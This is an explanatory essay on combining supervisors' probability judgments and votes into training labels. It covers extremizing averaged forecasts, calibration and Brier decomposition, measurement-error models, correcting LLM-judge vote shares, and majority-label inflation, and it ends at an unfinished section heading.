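# When a model should be more confident than the averaged judgments it was trained on

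## Why an average of good forecasts tends to be too cautious

Many machine-learning models learn from judgments that several people or models have made about the same case. For example, five radiologists each estimate the chance that a scan shows a tumour, and a model trains on scans paired with the average estimates. The people or models who make these judgments are the *supervisors*, and the mean of their probabilities (or the share of their yes votes) is the *averaged label*. Statisticians who study how to combine forecasts have found that such averages tend to lie too close to the *base rate*, which is the probability of the event before anyone looks at the particular case. Moving the average further from the base rate often makes it more accurate. Forecasters call this extremizing; a plainer word is *sharpening*. A model that reproduces averaged labels tends to be too cautious as well,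 so sharpening its predictions might improve them, but it might also make them overconfident. The result depends largely on what information the supervisors had and how much of it they had in common.

Suppose five supervisors each give a case a 70% probability. The averaged label is 70%, and a model that fits its labels well will output 70% for cases of that kind. If all five read the same document and reasoned about it in the same way, 70% is right, because the panel amounts to one opinion given five times. But if each read a different document that justified 70% on its own, someone who had read all five would usually be much more confident than any of the supervisors. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a panel whose members all say 60% based on different information, and argues that a person who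 knew all of it "would have a right to much higher confidence".

No averaging rule can supply that extra confidence, because a mean or median always lies between the lowest and highest reports, which here are the same number. The philosophers Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use the term "unanimity preservation" for the underlying principle that an opinion everyone holds becomes the group's opinion. They find it very compelling as a rule of fair procedure but possibly mistaken as a rule for getting at the truth. In their view, averaging probabilities can be justified on grounds of fairness but not accuracy.

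### Calibration, the Brier score and log odds

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events she rates at probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%. Calibration by itself is easy. In Phoenix, it rains on about one day in ten, so a forecaster there can say 10% every morning and stay calibrated. But her forecasts lack *sharpness*, which is their distance from the base rate.

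*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses rain in Phoenix to argue for measuring how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. By that measure, a 40% forecast of rain in Phoenix is more extreme than a 30% forecast. Baron and colleagues, like several other authors, measure from one half, which makes the 40% forecast less extreme. The choice can reverse the direction of a correction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing that average towards the nearer end of the scale lowers it, but it should go up because the forecasters' evidence pointed towards rain.

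The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. With μ for the base rate, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + μ(1 − μ)

*Reliability* is the mean squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. It is zero for a calibrated forecaster. *Resolution* is the mean squared distance of those frequencies from the base rate, so it is higher when a forecaster separates likelier cases from less likely ones. The last term depends only on the events. The lazy forecaster in Phoenix has zero reliability and zero resolution, so the score is just the last term, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Poor resolution is a more serious failing than poor reliability. Reliability can be fixed by replacing each stated probability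 with the frequency observed for it, but resolution can be improved only by finding more evidence.

The *log odds* of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 70% has 0.85, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, and they are the natural scale for combining independent pieces of evidence because the effects of each piece add.

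### Two forecasters and a coin

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives a simple example of the problem. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody picks one at random, and two forecasters must estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Each sees one flip land heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so the odds that it is two-headed move from 1:1 to 2:1, and both forecasters correctly say 2/3.

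If both forecasters watched the same flip, they have one piece of evidence, and the right combined answer is 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, the odds are 4:1, and the right answer is 4/5. The forecasters reason perfectly and give the same reports in both cases, so nobody who has only the reports can tell which answer is right. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar conclude that any rule for combining forecasts needs an assumption about how the forecasters' information overlaps, and that this assumption has to come from knowledge of the particular problem.

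In the separate-flips case, a forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and says 0.

| The two flips | How often | Average of the two reports | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 5/8 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| One head, one tail | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Both tails | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The base rate is 1/2. When the average is 2/3, the true probability is higher still, and when the average is 1/3, the event never happens. Forecasting 1/2 every time gives a Brier score of 0.25. One forecaster alone scores 0.167, the average of the two scores 0.139, and the right answers score 0.100, so averaging does help. The average's resolution, which measures how well it separates likely cases from unlikely ones, is 0.15, as high as that of the right answers. The whole remaining gap of 0.039 is the reliability term, which measures how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities. This is the most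 favourable situation for sharpening, because the average has kept all the useful information and only its probabilities need rescaling.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar give another example, in which even complete knowledge of how the forecasters' information overlaps is not enough to determine the right combined forecast. A case belongs to one of four equally common types, A, B, C or D. One forecaster learns whether the type is in {A, B}, the other learns whether it is in {A, C}, and these two facts are independent. Suppose the event's probability is 70% in types A, B and C and 30% in type D. On a case of type A both forecasters say 70%, which is right. If the probabilities are instead 100% in A, 40% in B and C, and 60% in D, each forecaster still says 70% or 50% as before, but the event is certain when both say 70%. If they are 40% in A, 100% in B and C, and 0% in D, the forecasters' reports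 are again unchanged, but when both say 70% the right forecast is 40%, well below the base rate of 60%. Two clues can therefore each favour an event and together count against it. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar doubt that anyone will ever know the structure of real information so exactly, and they go on to a model with simpler assumptions.

### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is never calibrated

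The coin's average was too cautious, and Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that the problem is general. Suppose two or more calibrated forecasters do not always agree, and at least two of them get positive weights, with all weights fixed in advance and summing to one. Their weighted average is then uncalibrated and too close to the base rate. Dawid and colleagues had shown this for two forecasters in 1995, and Satopää and Ungar later extended the result from probabilities to forecasts of any single number, such as an economy's output next quarter.

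To see where the caution comes from, let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), pᵢ supervisor i's probability, and p̄ the plain average of the N supervisors' probabilities.

Start with one calibrated supervisor. Among the cases where she says p, the mean of Y is p. Over all cases, therefore, the mean of Y × pᵢ equals the mean of pᵢ², and the mean of pᵢ equals the base rate μ. Subtracting μ² from both sides of the first equality gives

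Cov(Y, pᵢ) = Var(pᵢ).

The variance of a calibrated supervisor's reports equals their covariance with the truth. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) builds on this identity and interprets the variance of a calibrated forecaster's reports as the amount of information she uses. This variance ranges from zero, for a forecaster who knows nothing and always reports the base rate, to the variance of the outcome itself, for one who knows everything and always reports 0 or 1.

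Now take the average. Covariances average along with the forecasts, so Cov(Y, p̄) is the mean of the supervisors' variances. The best straight line for predicting the outcome from the average has the slope Cov(Y, p̄)/Var(p̄), which is

slope = (mean of the supervisors' variances) / (variance of their average).

An average of the supervisors' reports typically varies less than the reports themselves, which pushes the slope above the value of exactly 1 that a calibrated average would have by the identity for a single supervisor. Since calibrated supervisors all have the same mean report, μ, the numerator exceeds the denominator by the mean squared distance between the supervisors' reports and their average on the same case. The slope is therefore greater than 1 unless the supervisors agree on every case. When the average is ten points above the base rate, the fitted line puts the frequency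 of the event more than ten points above it.

Whether the five supervisors' unanimous 70% is too low depends on how often they disagree on other cases, not on their agreement in this one. If a panel of calibrated supervisors disagrees often over a thousand cases, its members have a lot of separate information, and their unanimous 70% should be sharpened more than that of a panel that always agrees.

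A slope above 1 describes the cases as a whole, and the average may still be right in a particular case. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives an example in which two forecasters estimate the probability that a fair die shows an even number. One learns only whether the die shows a one, and says 0 if it does and 3/5 if it does not. The other learns only whether it shows a six, and says 1 if it does and 2/5 if it does not. When the die shows two, three, four or five, the reports are 3/5 and 2/5, and their average of 50% is right. When it shows a one, the average is 20% and the truth is 0. When it shows a six, the average is 80% and the truth is 1. Each forecaster's reports have a variance of 0.05 and the average has a variance of 0.03, so the slope is 5/3. Multiplying the average's distance from one half by 5/3 turns 20%, 50% and 80% into 0, 50% and 100%,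 which are all correct. With real supervisors, a straight-line correction will usually be only an approximation. In the coin example the slope is 3/2, which moves 2/3 only as far as 3/4 when the right answer is 4/5, and moves a report of 0 below zero.

The result also holds when some forecasters know more than others. Suppose one forecaster sees a single flip of the coin, and her colleague sees that flip and another. If both flips land heads, their forecasts are about 67% and 80%, which average to about 73%. The right answer is the colleague's 80%, because he already knows everything she knows, so including her forecast only makes the average too cautious.

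Using the median doesn't solve the problem either. Satopää considers every rule whose result falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree. These include nearly all medians, trimmed means and geometric means, as well as averages of log odds. He proves that no such rule can use all the information in calibrated forecasts if each forecaster has a finite amount of information, which he argues is always true in the physical world. This result is weaker than the one for fixed-weight averages, because it shows that these rules waste or distort information but not that each of them is too cautious. Satopää and Ungar do argue that medians also tend to be too cautious, since they too reduce variance.

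### What an average does to private and shared knowledge

The proof shows that the variance falls and leaves open what has been lost. Satopää answers with a small hierarchy. Three interns each make a calibrated forecast of some quantity whose mean is zero, from three unrelated bodies of evidence. Call their forecasts A, B and S. One expert hears from the interns behind A and S and reports A + S. Another hears from those behind B and S and reports B + S. A decision-maker hears only the experts. The ideal answer is A + B + S, and the average of the two reports is

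½A + ½B + S.

The average gives the right weight to what the experts all know, but too little to what only one of them knows. With two experts, that private knowledge gets half its proper weight, and with five it gets a fifth.

Satopää uses this example to correct the common explanation that averages go wrong because they count shared information too often. The average here counts it once, and the decision-maker would do better to over-count it. If A, B and S have equal variances, the best fixed-weight combination of the two reports gives each a weight of 2/3, for a total of ⅔A + ⅔B + 4/3 S. The shared part now has too much weight, but the private parts are closer to the weight they should have, and the forecast improves on balance. The decision-maker cannot give the private parts more weight without also giving the shared part more, because each report is a single number. A supervisor's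 70% cannot be separated into what everybody saw and what only she saw, which limits any correction that works from averaged labels.

The same reasoning explains why plain averaging works well when people share the same information. At a country fair in Plymouth in 1906, 787 people who had all looked at the same ox guessed its weight, and their average was 1,197 pounds against a true weight of 1,198. For forecasts of political and economic events, where people draw on many different sources, Satopää notes that moving the average away from one half improved it significantly.

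### Two separate reasons for sharpening

Baron and colleagues trace the caution of averaged forecasts to two causes, and only one of them has to do with missing information.

The first cause is random error on a scale that ends at 0% and 100%. Suppose the right probability for a case is 90%, and three supervisors make errors on the log-odds scale: one errs downwards by 1.5, one is exactly right, and one errs upwards by 1.5. They report about 67%, 90% and 97.6%. The two errors are the same size in log odds, but the upward one has only ten percentage points of room, so it moves the probability less than the downward one does, and the average is 85%. Any random error near the end of the scale pulls the average towards one half, even when the supervisors all have the same evidence. The median here is still 90%, as is the probability obtained by averaging the log odds and converting back. Baron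 and colleagues similarly find that this kind of distortion does not affect the median or, arguably, the mean of the log odds.

The other cause is that forecasters don't know what the rest of the panel knows. A sensible forecaster who has seen a fifth of the evidence hedges for the four fifths she hasn't seen. Everyone else on the panel does the same, so the pooled forecast is still hedged, even though the panel as a whole has seen the evidence that each member lacked. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds. Baron and colleagues show that one family of transformations can approximately undo both distortions, with different settings for the mean and the median, and that comparing the mean with the median can in principle help to tell the two distortions apart.

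When the base rate is close to one half, the corrections for random error and for hedging nearly always point the same way. They can conflict when the event is rare or very common, because random error pulls an average towards one half while hedging keeps it near the base rate. For example, a disease might have a base rate of 5% and an averaged label of 20%. The right probability is below 20% if the supervisors only made random errors around it, but above 20% if they were careful and each had different evidence. Anyone who sharpens labels for rare or very common events needs to know which problem is larger before deciding whether to raise or lower them.

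### Evidence that adds, and a base rate that must not

There is one situation in which the right combined answer is easy to calculate. Suppose the supervisors' pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the outcome is fixed, as two flips of the same coin are. Each supervisor started from the base rate and moved some distance in log odds, and that distance is the strength of her evidence. To combine the panel, start from the base rate once and add all the movements:

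combined log odds = base-rate log odds + sum over supervisors of (her log odds − base-rate log odds).

In the coin example, the base rate is 50%, or log odds of zero. Each forecaster moved the odds by a factor of two, so together they move the odds by a factor of four, to 4:1, which is a probability of 4/5.

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses two examples to show that the base rate affects whether the combined forecast should be above or below the average. In both, two experts start from the same base rate, gather independent evidence and arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence of 3:1 against, and the combined answer is 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence of 3:1 in favour, and the combined answer is 50%.

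For the five supervisors at 70%, the range is wider still. If the base rate is 50%, combining their independent evidence gives 98.6%. If the base rate is 70%, the supervisors have found nothing that moves them, and the answer remains 70%. If it is 90%, each of them has found a reason for doubt, and five independent reasons lower the probability to about 1%. Satopää gives an example in which one doctor reads a scan, another reads a blood test, and each gives a patient a 90% chance of being healthy. He concludes that the combined figure must be above 90%. This also depends on the base rate, because both tests came back clean and so each doctor must have moved up to 90% from a lower probability.

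Lichtendahl and colleagues explain sharpening as a way to remove surplus weight on the base rate, which every supervisor's report includes but the combined forecast needs only once. This is consistent with Satopää's finding that averages count shared knowledge correctly, because the two accounts describe the same error. Adding up five supervisors' log odds counts the base rate five times and each private piece of evidence once. Averaging divides that sum by five, so the base rate counts once and each private piece counts for a fifth. In both cases the base rate has five times the weight it should have relative to the private evidence.

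The rule needs sources that are independent given the outcome, and separate sources are not always independent in that sense. In one of Lichtendahl and colleagues' models, two analysts estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Both start by treating every default rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each then sees the records of two other borrowers. Suppose all four of those borrowers defaulted. Each analyst correctly says 3/4, and the rule for independent evidence would combine the two reports into 90%. Somebody who had all four records would say 5/6, or 83%. The rule gives too high a figure because the records bear on the next borrower only through the unknown default rate, and even knowing that rate exactly would leave the next borrower's behaviour uncertain.

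The correction nearly disappears when the analysts have more data. If each has seen 98 separate records, 74 of them defaults, each again says 75%, and the pooled records give 75.3%. A reader of the online essay made the same objection with an urn. If two people each draw a large sample and find that a quarter of the balls are black, they should not conclude that the next ball has less than a one-in-four chance of being black. The supervisors here have entirely separate data, but the plain average is almost exactly right because each data set is already large enough to establish the underlying rate, which is all the data can show. The proof by variances covers this case, since supervisors with large samples of the same population give nearly identical answers to each question, and a panel that rarely disagrees has a slope close to 1.

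Shared evidence also shrinks the correction. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that it can even reverse the correction, so that the best forecast is closer to the base rate than the average is. In *Bayesian aggregation of two forecasts in the partial information framework*, Ernst, Pemantle and colleagues work out the best combination of two forecasts for every degree of overlap in evidence between none and full.

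### When the supervisors see the same thing and make mistakes

The analysis since the coin example has assumed that supervisors disagree because they know different things. Statisticians long preferred another explanation, the *measurement-error* view. On this view, each case has a right probability θ, the one an ideal forecaster would give, and each supervisor tries to report θ but misses by a random error of her own. Disagreement is then only error, and averaging corrects for it because independent errors cancel. If the errors have a mean of zero on the probability scale, one should average probabilities. If they have a mean of zero on the log-odds scale, one should average log odds.

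On this view the proof fails at its first step, because such supervisors are not calibrated. If each supervisor reports θ plus an error, ignoring the ends of the scale, her reports vary more than θ does, and only the variation in θ is related to the outcome. The slope of the outcome on her reports is therefore below 1, which means she is overconfident. Her highest reports are high partly because of error. Averaging reduces the error, so the slope rises towards 1 as the panel grows but stays below it. Sharpening such an average makes it worse, and a small panel's average should instead be moved slightly closer to the base rate.

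Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar raise three objections to the measurement-error view. First, its averages estimate θ instead of the outcome, so nobody should expect them to be calibrated. Second, it requires a "true" probability, which many philosophers would dispute, and it implausibly assumes that forecasters all apply the same procedure to the same data and make many small mistakes. Third, its averages often perform poorly in practice because they can never go beyond the most extreme report. The implausibility objection is strong for a panel of political forecasters with different newspapers and different contacts. It is weaker for labelled data, where five annotators may well read the same text under the same instructions and apply roughly the same procedure with small mistakes.

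People who look at the same thing may still use different information. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues analysed the guesses of 416 undergraduates who estimated the weights of 20 people from photographs. The students all saw the same pictures, but one may have looked at the face and another at the build. A model that explained their disagreement by differences in information outperformed the usual averages on these guesses, as it did on a set of political forecasts. So a shared source makes it more likely that averaging is enough, but doesn't guarantee it.

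The online essay gives a different argument for plain averaging. Suppose one expert on the panel has used all the available information, the others have nothing to add, and you cannot tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing their forecasts. Averaging is then correct, because each forecast is equally likely to be the good expert's. This does not conflict with Ranjan and Gneiting, because these experts are not individually calibrated. A 90% forecast from a randomly chosen panel member is probably worthless, and events given such a forecast happen less than 90% of the time.

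You can't tell from the reports alone which view is right. Suppose five supervisors' reports have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, so the variance of their average is 0.6 times that of a single supervisor's reports. If the supervisors are calibrated and have different information, the slope is 1/0.6, or 1.67. If they are all reading the same θ with independent errors, only half the variance in each supervisor's reports comes from θ, and the slope is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The reports would look statistically similar in both cases, but the average should move two thirds further from the base rate in the first and a sixth of the way back towards it in the second.

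With fifty such supervisors, the slope under pure error is 0.98, so the average needs almost no softening, but under different information the slope is 1.96 and the average remains too cautious. Most real panels presumably have both error and different information. Satopää shows that when forecasters report noisy versions of calibrated forecasts, typical averages remain inefficient under mild conditions, however many forecasters join. Recorded outcomes can help separate the two explanations. In the panels of five, the slope of the outcome on a single supervisor's reports would be 1 if the supervisors were calibrated and differently informed, and 0.5 if they were reading the same evidence with errors.

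## First step: establish what the labels measure

So far, the argument for sharpening has covered supervisors who state probabilities for something that turns out to be true or false. But supervisors often just vote yes or no, or pick the better of two outputs, and sometimes the question has no answer apart from what people think. An averaged label of 70% may therefore be a cautious estimate of a fact, an overconfident estimate of a fact, or an accurate report of opinion.

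### Probabilities, votes and preferences

A *stated probability* shows which way a supervisor leans and how strongly, while a *vote* shows only which way. If five radiologists each think a tumour is 70% likely, the mean of their probabilities is 70%, but all five vote yes, so their vote share is 100%. The mean may need sharpening, but the vote share is already as sharp as it can be. The proof that averages are too cautious covers calibrated probabilities, and a vote, read as a report of 0% or 100%, is calibrated only if the voter is never wrong.

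Votes are more common because stated probabilities cost more to collect. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, add that personal biases lead people to give different probabilities for the same case, and that skewed probabilities can harm the trained classifier. Doctors, for example, struggle to give an exact probability that a patient has a disease. They find it easier to judge how much more likely one patient is to have it than another, and Wang and colleagues train models on such differences instead.

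A *preference* is a vote on which of two outputs is better. Developers use preferences to train language models. The voter can be a person, but is often another language model, called an LLM judge. The label is the share of votes for the first output.

### A fact or a distribution of opinion

Whether a scan shows a tumour is a fact, but how offensive readers find a comment is a matter of opinion, and a model should predict the distribution of those opinions. If 70% of readers find the comment offensive, the correct answer is 70%, and sharpening that to 90% would misrepresent what readers think. The same applies to which of two answers people prefer. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that where people legitimately disagree about politeness, ambiguous pictures or the interpretation of sentences, the spread of labels is the correct target rather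 than a noisy estimate of one.

A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how opinion is divided among all readers. If five randomly chosen readers split 4–1, and every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the share among all readers is (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 71%, which is closer to one half than the panel's 80%. When the target is opinion, any adjustment to a small panel's raw vote share should therefore move it toward one half.

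The same kind of label can measure people's opinions or a fact. For example, people who choose between two computer programs may be saying which one they like or which one works. Researchers sometimes treat the same labels both ways. ChaosNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which 100 people judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) counts the majority's answer as correct and everything else as error. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) instead takes the whole distribution of answers as the target.

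*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes skin lesions among the cases where a model should match the spread of expert labels. That is right if the model is meant to predict what a dermatologist will say. But a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is malignant, and a patient wants the probability that it is, which may be far from the share of dermatologists who suspect malignancy.

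For less obvious cases, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical diagnostic of whether a set of labels behaves as if there were one shared truth or a different truth for each supervisor. Under a shared truth, the paper divides error into three parts. The first comes from the item, such as the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", which leaves open what can talk. The second comes from a supervisor's lasting habits or lack of expertise, and the third from passing circumstances such as fatigue. More votes average out errors from fatigue, and a more varied panel may average out errors from habits, but errors from the item affect everyone who reads it.

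### From a split vote to a probability

Suppose the target is a fact, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. Five supervisors each vote correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. Four vote yes and one votes no. Each yes multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each no divides them by the same amount, so

odds = (7/3)⁴ ÷ (7/3) = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7,

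which is a probability of 93%. The vote share of 80% is too cautious. If the supervisors are right only 55% of the time, the same split gives odds of (0.55/0.45)³, or about 1.8, and a probability of 65%. Now the vote share is already too confident. The two figures agree when accuracy is a little over 61%.

The base rate matters as much as accuracy. The table gives the probability of yes after a 4–1 vote in favour.

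| Accuracy of each supervisor | Base rate 50% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 17% |
| 61% | 79% | 30% |
| 70% | 93% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99% |

Only the margin of votes matters in this calculation. A 52–49 vote among 101 supervisors has the same margin as a 4–1 vote, so at 70% accuracy and an even base rate it also gives a probability of 93%, even though the vote share is barely above one half. No single sharpening factor can therefore turn vote shares into probabilities for panels of different sizes.

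The calculation needs two assumptions, which *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states for people who code political texts. Each coder's mistakes must be independent of the others', and the text must influence the codes only through the true label. The second assumption is more demanding because it rules out texts that mislead their readers.

### Undoing random error in a trained model

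A trained model usually sees the case and not the votes. If it has learned well from the vote shares of many similar cases, its output q is the share of yes votes to expect on a case like this one. Let p be the probability that the true answer is yes, and let every supervisor be right with probability a. Yes votes come from supervisors who are right about a true yes and from supervisors who are wrong about a true no:

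q = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

With a = 0.7, an output of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.3)/0.4, or 0.75. The correction multiplies the output's distance from 0.5 by 1/(2a − 1), which is 2.5 in this case.

This formula applies to a model's output, not to one panel's split vote, which needs its own calculation. Putting the panel's 80% into it gives 125%, which is impossible. A panel of five can reach 80% through luck, but a model that has averaged over many panels should not. At 70% accuracy, the model's output should stay between 0.3, when the answer is certainly no, and 0.7, when it is certainly yes. Panel size does not affect this range, because a larger panel makes the expected share easier to learn without changing it. If a model often gives outputs well outside the range, either the accuracy figure is wrong or accuracy varies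 from case to case.

The formula measures distance from one half, but it also handles rare events correctly. With a base rate of 10% and 70% accuracy, the average vote share is 34%, because mistaken yes votes on the many negative cases outnumber the correct ones. The formula converts a model output of 40% to 25%. This lowers the estimate but moves the case from 6 points above the average output of 34% to 15 points above the base rate of 10%. Enlarging the output's distance from the true base rate instead would have pushed the 40% up.

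Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general version, in which supervisors can mislabel true yes cases and true no cases at different rates and both rates can vary by case. Epidemiologists have long used the same algebra, as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges. If the judge recognises a share s₁ of the true yes cases and a share s₀ of the true no cases, the true rate is

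(q + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1),

which reduces to the formula above when both shares equal a.

The correction is also useful for preferences. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that when an LLM judge stands in for people, the win rate it gives an output is a distorted measure of how often people prefer that output. Suppose the judge picks the output people prefer 70% of the time, whether that is A or B, and favours A in 60% of comparisons. The human preference rate for A is then 75%. That figure is the distribution of opinion, and sharpening it again would be a mistake.

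Dividing by 2a − 1 greatly magnifies errors when supervisors are barely better than chance. At 55% accuracy the divisor is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the model's output becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. Fiedler notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of 2a − 1.

### Errors that come from the case

The correction assumes that a true answer exists, that the supervisors' accuracy a is known, and that a is the same for yes cases and no cases. It also assumes that a is the same for every case, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose supervisors are right 90% of the time on the easy half of the cases and guess on the other half, so their average accuracy is 70%. If an easy case has a true probability of 60%, the expected vote share is 58%, and correcting it with the average accuracy gives 70%. If the true probability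 is 80%, the correction gives 110%.

The correction does worse on cases that mislead people. If supervisors are right only 40% of the time on some type of case, and the true probability there is 90%, the expected vote share is 42%. The correction lowers it to 30%, further from the truth.

Menon and colleagues prove that even when supervisors' accuracy varies from case to case, the expected vote share lies on the same side of one half as the true probability, as long as supervisors are better than chance on every case and equally accurate on yes and no. A model trained on votes can therefore still identify the likelier answer, even if the error rates are unknown. Other thresholds shift with the error rate. To act only when the true probability exceeds 90%, one should require a vote share above 82% where supervisors err 10% of the time, and above 66% where they err 30% of the time. Working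 out how confident to be therefore requires knowing the error rate for each case.

Studies of LLM judges have found this problem in real data. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the correction was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. On one of the study's two subjects, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that if harder content also reaches more people, error rates from a convenience sample make the correction inaccurate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of LLM judges that check automated transaction agents, describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing. The formula then gives an estimate of zero or less, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

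When supervisors make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to the case, such as a bad afternoon, the expected vote share stays the same, so the correction for a trained model still holds. The calculation for a split vote fails, because it treats one shared mistake as several independent ones. In practice, though, supervisors mostly share errors because something in the case misleads them all. A model given the same feature can learn the mistake, and sharpening then makes the model more confident in it.

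Kohli measured how much this matters for nine LLM judges from seven model families on 1,000 ChaosNLI items. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right on 99.99%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Since "right" here means agreement with the majority of 100 people, some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer judges on another kind of task. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose between pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. They averaged 92% accuracy, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

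Shared errors also distort estimates of accuracy. The safest way to measure accuracy is to check some labels against known answers. Where no answers exist, statisticians can infer each supervisor's error rates from patterns of agreement. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that three supervisors are enough under mild conditions, if they label enough of the same items. But the method assumes that errors are independent, so shared errors make supervisors look more accurate than they are. Suppose supervisors are 70% accurate, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and yes and no are equally common. Any two of them agree on 79% of cases, the same rate as independent supervisors who are 88% accurate. At 88%, a 4–1 vote seems to justify a probability of 99.8%, so the overestimate can lead to overconfidence when combining votes. It also makes the correction for a trained model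 too small, which can lead to excessive caution.

### Majority votes or every vote

Many datasets contain neither probabilities nor vote shares, because their makers reduced each panel's votes to a single majority label. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse how this affects a trained model. In their theory, each case's score is a weighted sum of its features. Every supervisor votes yes with a probability that is one half when the score is zero and increases with the score. In the basic version, this probability is the logistic function of the score, so the score is the log odds of a yes vote. The m supervisors vote independently given the case.

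Cheng and colleagues compare two ways of fitting a logistic regression. One uses every vote, and with enough data it recovers the correct weights, so its outputs match the probability that a supervisor says yes. The other uses only the majority label. It gets the relative weights right but inflates all of them by a factor that grows in proportion to the square root of the number of supervisors voting on each case. If 70% of supervisors would say yes to a case, the majority of a panel of five says yes 84% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 51 does so more than 99% of the time. The model fitted to majority labels learns how often the majority says yes, and that frequency becomes more extreme as the panel grows.

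Majority labels also discard useful information. They are uncertain only for cases near the boundary, and only uncertain cases help locate the boundary. As the number of votes per case, m, grows, the fraction of these cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The variance of the estimated direction therefore falls in proportion to 1/√m with majority labels and to 1/m with every vote. The advantage of keeping every vote is small when votes split almost evenly on most cases and large when most cases are easy.

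This advantage depends on correctly modeling how supervisors vote. If the assumed curve from score to probability is wrong, extra votes per case eventually stop improving the all-votes fit, while the majority fit keeps improving at its slower rate. Cheng and colleagues see this as a reason to clean labels when nobody can model the supervisors well. They also show that estimating each supervisor's skill first, then fitting to all the votes, can restore the faster rate.

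The majority labels alone are not enough to undo the inflation. Cheng and colleagues prove that panels of different sizes, with different voting behaviour, can produce exactly the same distribution of cases and majority labels even though the correct weights differ in scale. Working out the size of the correction therefore also requires knowing how many people voted and how they vote.

In this theory, "calibrated" means that the model's confidence matches the share of supervisors who would say yes. Suppose the sign of the score is the true answer, as in the skill model that Cheng and colleagues borrow from research on crowdsourcing. Then the true answer is yes whenever 70% of supervisors say yes. The all-votes model's 70% accurately forecasts the next vote but is far too low as a probability that the true answer is yes, so the inflation from majority labels moves it in the right direction.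 Relying on that inflation is risky with real supervisors, because it grows with the size of the panel even when the extra members repeat one another's mistakes.

The experiments on human labels have the same limit. In one, 39 people had labelled each of 108 photographs as showing an indigo bunting or a blue grosbeak, two similar blue birds. In another, about 50 people had labelled each image in CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. More than 80% of those images had unanimous labels, and the two methods hardly differed on the full set, so Cheng and colleagues kept 441 images on which at most 90% of people agreed. In both tests the all-votes model had lower classification error and lower calibration error. Both measures compared predictions with people's votes, even though the species of a bird is a fact. A third experiment used true answers. Neural networks of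 adjustable accuracy labelled 60,000 images, and training on every vote gave fewer errors than training on majority labels or using two standard methods of inferring the true label. These networks, which simulated human labellers, voted exactly as the fitted model assumed, which favoured training on every vote.

### Training on disagreement

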